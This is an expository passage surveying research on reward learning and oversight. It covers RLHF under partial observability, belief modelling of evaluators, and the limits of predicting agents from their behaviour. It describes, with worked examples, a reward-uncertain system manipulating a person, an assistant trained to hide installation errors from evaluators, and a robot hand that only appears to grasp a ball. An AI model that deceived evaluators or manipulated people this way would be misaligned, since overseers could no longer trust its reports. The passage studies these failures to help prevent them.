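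Uncertainty about which reward counts can give a system a reason to manipulate people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can leave a person alone or change them so that they pursue a new goal perfectly. The system assigns a 99% probability to the person's original reward counting in either case, and a 1% probability to the new goal counting after the change. In an example, leaving the person alone has a value of 50. After the change, the new goal would have a value of 100 and the original reward would fall to 49.8. The expected value of changing the person is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3, so the system changes them. If the person is not fully rational, the system has a further reason to take over, because it could pursue the original reward better than the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model doesn't include self-determination, which would count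 against manipulating the person.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

AI systems also learn from what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare two things that a system did. The developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the system to score highly on it. They usually assume that people follow the same noisy choice rule as in the earlier models, so the log odds of preferring x to y are γ[R(x) − R(y)], where R is the total reward of everything that happened. This normative assumption about the planner rules out evaluators who reliably prefer the worse option. If evaluators see everything, enough comparisons determine R up to a constant, which suffices to find the best policy.

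Evaluators often do not see everything. A chatbot may read web pages or run programs that its user never looks at. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, therefore assume that people judge by the total reward they expect after seeing an observation o:

Σ_x B(x | o) R(x)

B(x | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to x having happened after observing o. A standard training method ignores B and treats the evaluator's expected value under B as the real value of what the system did.

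In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, which makes a failed installation look the same as one it never attempted. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. An evaluator who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so expects a value of −0.6.

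| What the assistant does | Average value according to the evaluator | Real average value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the installation and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts the installation and hides errors | 2.7 | 0 |

Training on this feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, the assistant will hide them unless the evaluator thinks there is at least a five in six chance that a missing message means a hidden failure.

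Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes the evaluator overestimate the results more than the best policy would. If evaluators are instead too suspicious and assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the assistant gives up some real value to avoid being underestimated.

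They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these problems must occur whenever training leads to a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse. For any policy,

value according to the evaluator − real value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Compared with the best policy, the learned policy has a higher value according to the evaluator but a lower real value, so the left side is larger. The learned policy must therefore produce more overestimation or less underestimation.

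A method that knows B can avoid some of these errors. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that used the correct B found it in three. But knowing what the evaluators believe is not always enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the evaluator considers both possibilities equally likely, adding 10 to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other does not change any feedback. A system that learned the altered values could still prefer to hide errors. In general, the feedback cannot rule out any change to the rewards that has an expected value of zero after every observation. Lang and colleagues' theory predicted such an ambiguity in the one case where their method failed. It also predicted one in a case where the method succeeded, and they attributed that success to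 luck.

In practice, a researcher would know B only approximately. If there is no such ambiguity, small errors in B lead to only small errors in R. This helps a researcher who roughly knows what evaluators believe, but not one who has to infer their beliefs from the same feedback.

Listing a probability for every possible course of events is also unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of a few features. One of its examples is a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. A system that attributes this approval to what the hand did will learn to place the hand in front of the ball. If the system is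 also given what the evaluators believed, it can attribute the approval to grasping instead.

In their model, an evaluator's score is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they like it. In one example, the relevant features of computer code are security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator scores four pieces of code, one of which contains a security flaw that the evaluator misses. The evaluator's dislike of security flaws doesn't affect these scores, so a reward that favors flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalizes them. A system that wrongly assumes the evaluator saw the flaw would conclude that the evaluator doesn't mind it, because the score is the same as if the flaw were absent.

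Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the other flaw. In general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting multiples of the features that evaluators believe they see in the examples can produce the real features of anything the system might do. Evaluators can therefore be wrong about some examples, provided that the system has accurate information about what they believed about each one.

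Lang and Forré accept a broader model of those beliefs in place of an exact one, provided it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Broadening the model helps meet the first condition but can make the second harder to meet, because a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the features that people care about. This remains a proposal, and it would also require those representations to capture people's mistakes.

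Sometimes the learning system also has an incomplete view. It may see only what a user types and have to estimate the user's goals or situation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies how errors in the system's model of these hidden states affect the reward it learns. A wrong model produces wrong estimates of the hidden state, which distort the preference comparisons and therefore the reward. More comparisons reduce the random error but not the error caused by the wrong model.

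Errors in the estimated state could also grow with each step of a conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that their expected size stays within 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error added at each step, provided that

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states that follow from any two present states under the same action. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap between the observations that two states produce. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P has to be above 0.6, so the hidden state has to change quickly and depend little on its past. But if Ivan believes in his supplement today, he will almost certainly believe in it tomorrow, so κ_P is close to 0, and the condition fails unless observations reveal almost nothing about the state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the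 errors might still stay small for lasting beliefs, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Predicting an AI agent from its behavior

Predicting what an AI agent will do poses the same problem in reverse. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent's behavior in one environment reveals about its choices in another. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer knows the agent's goal and knows that the agent chooses whatever best achieves it according to its internal model of the world. The observer also knows that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment, a property they call grounding.

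Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. All of these patients do well with A, and half do well with B. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure into this range. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure has changed. The system could expect all of them to do well, or none.

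| Treatment | Lowest success rate the system could expect | Highest success rate the system could expect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 80% |

The observer cannot rule out either treatment, because the ranges overlap. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both match the original data perfectly. In one, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. In the other, A succeeds 40% and B 80%.

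They prove that an observer can rule out a decision in such a case only if the lowest possible value of some other decision is higher than the highest possible value of that one. This is easier when the new situation was already common in the original environment. If 90% of the original patients had been in the range, with the same success rates among them, the system would have to expect a success rate between 90% and 100% for A and between 45% and 55% for B, so the observer could rule out B. Knowing that the agent's model is also accurate in other environments can narrow the ranges further. But if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed without learning what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data.

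An observer can learn even less from behavior about how an agent would judge its own decisions. Under one definition of fairness, a decision is fair to a person if its expected result would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever an agent does, it could consider its decisions perfectly fair by this definition or very unfair. An observer can learn somewhat more about how much harm the agent believes its decisions cause. A treatment harms a patient if the patient does badly with it but would have done well with the other one. In the original environment, 60% of all patients do well with A and 40% with B, so the system could believe that choosing A over B harms anywhere from none to 40% of patients.

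The bounds widen under more realistic assumptions. With exact grounding and a known goal, the system might expect A to do up to 40 percentage points worse than B in the new environment. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's model to be slightly inaccurate, this figure rose to about 55 points. They also considered a system that had learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of the intended one. If its measure is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the intended measure is, the system might rate A up to 64 points below B. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the figure is 100 points, which means no difference can be ruled out.
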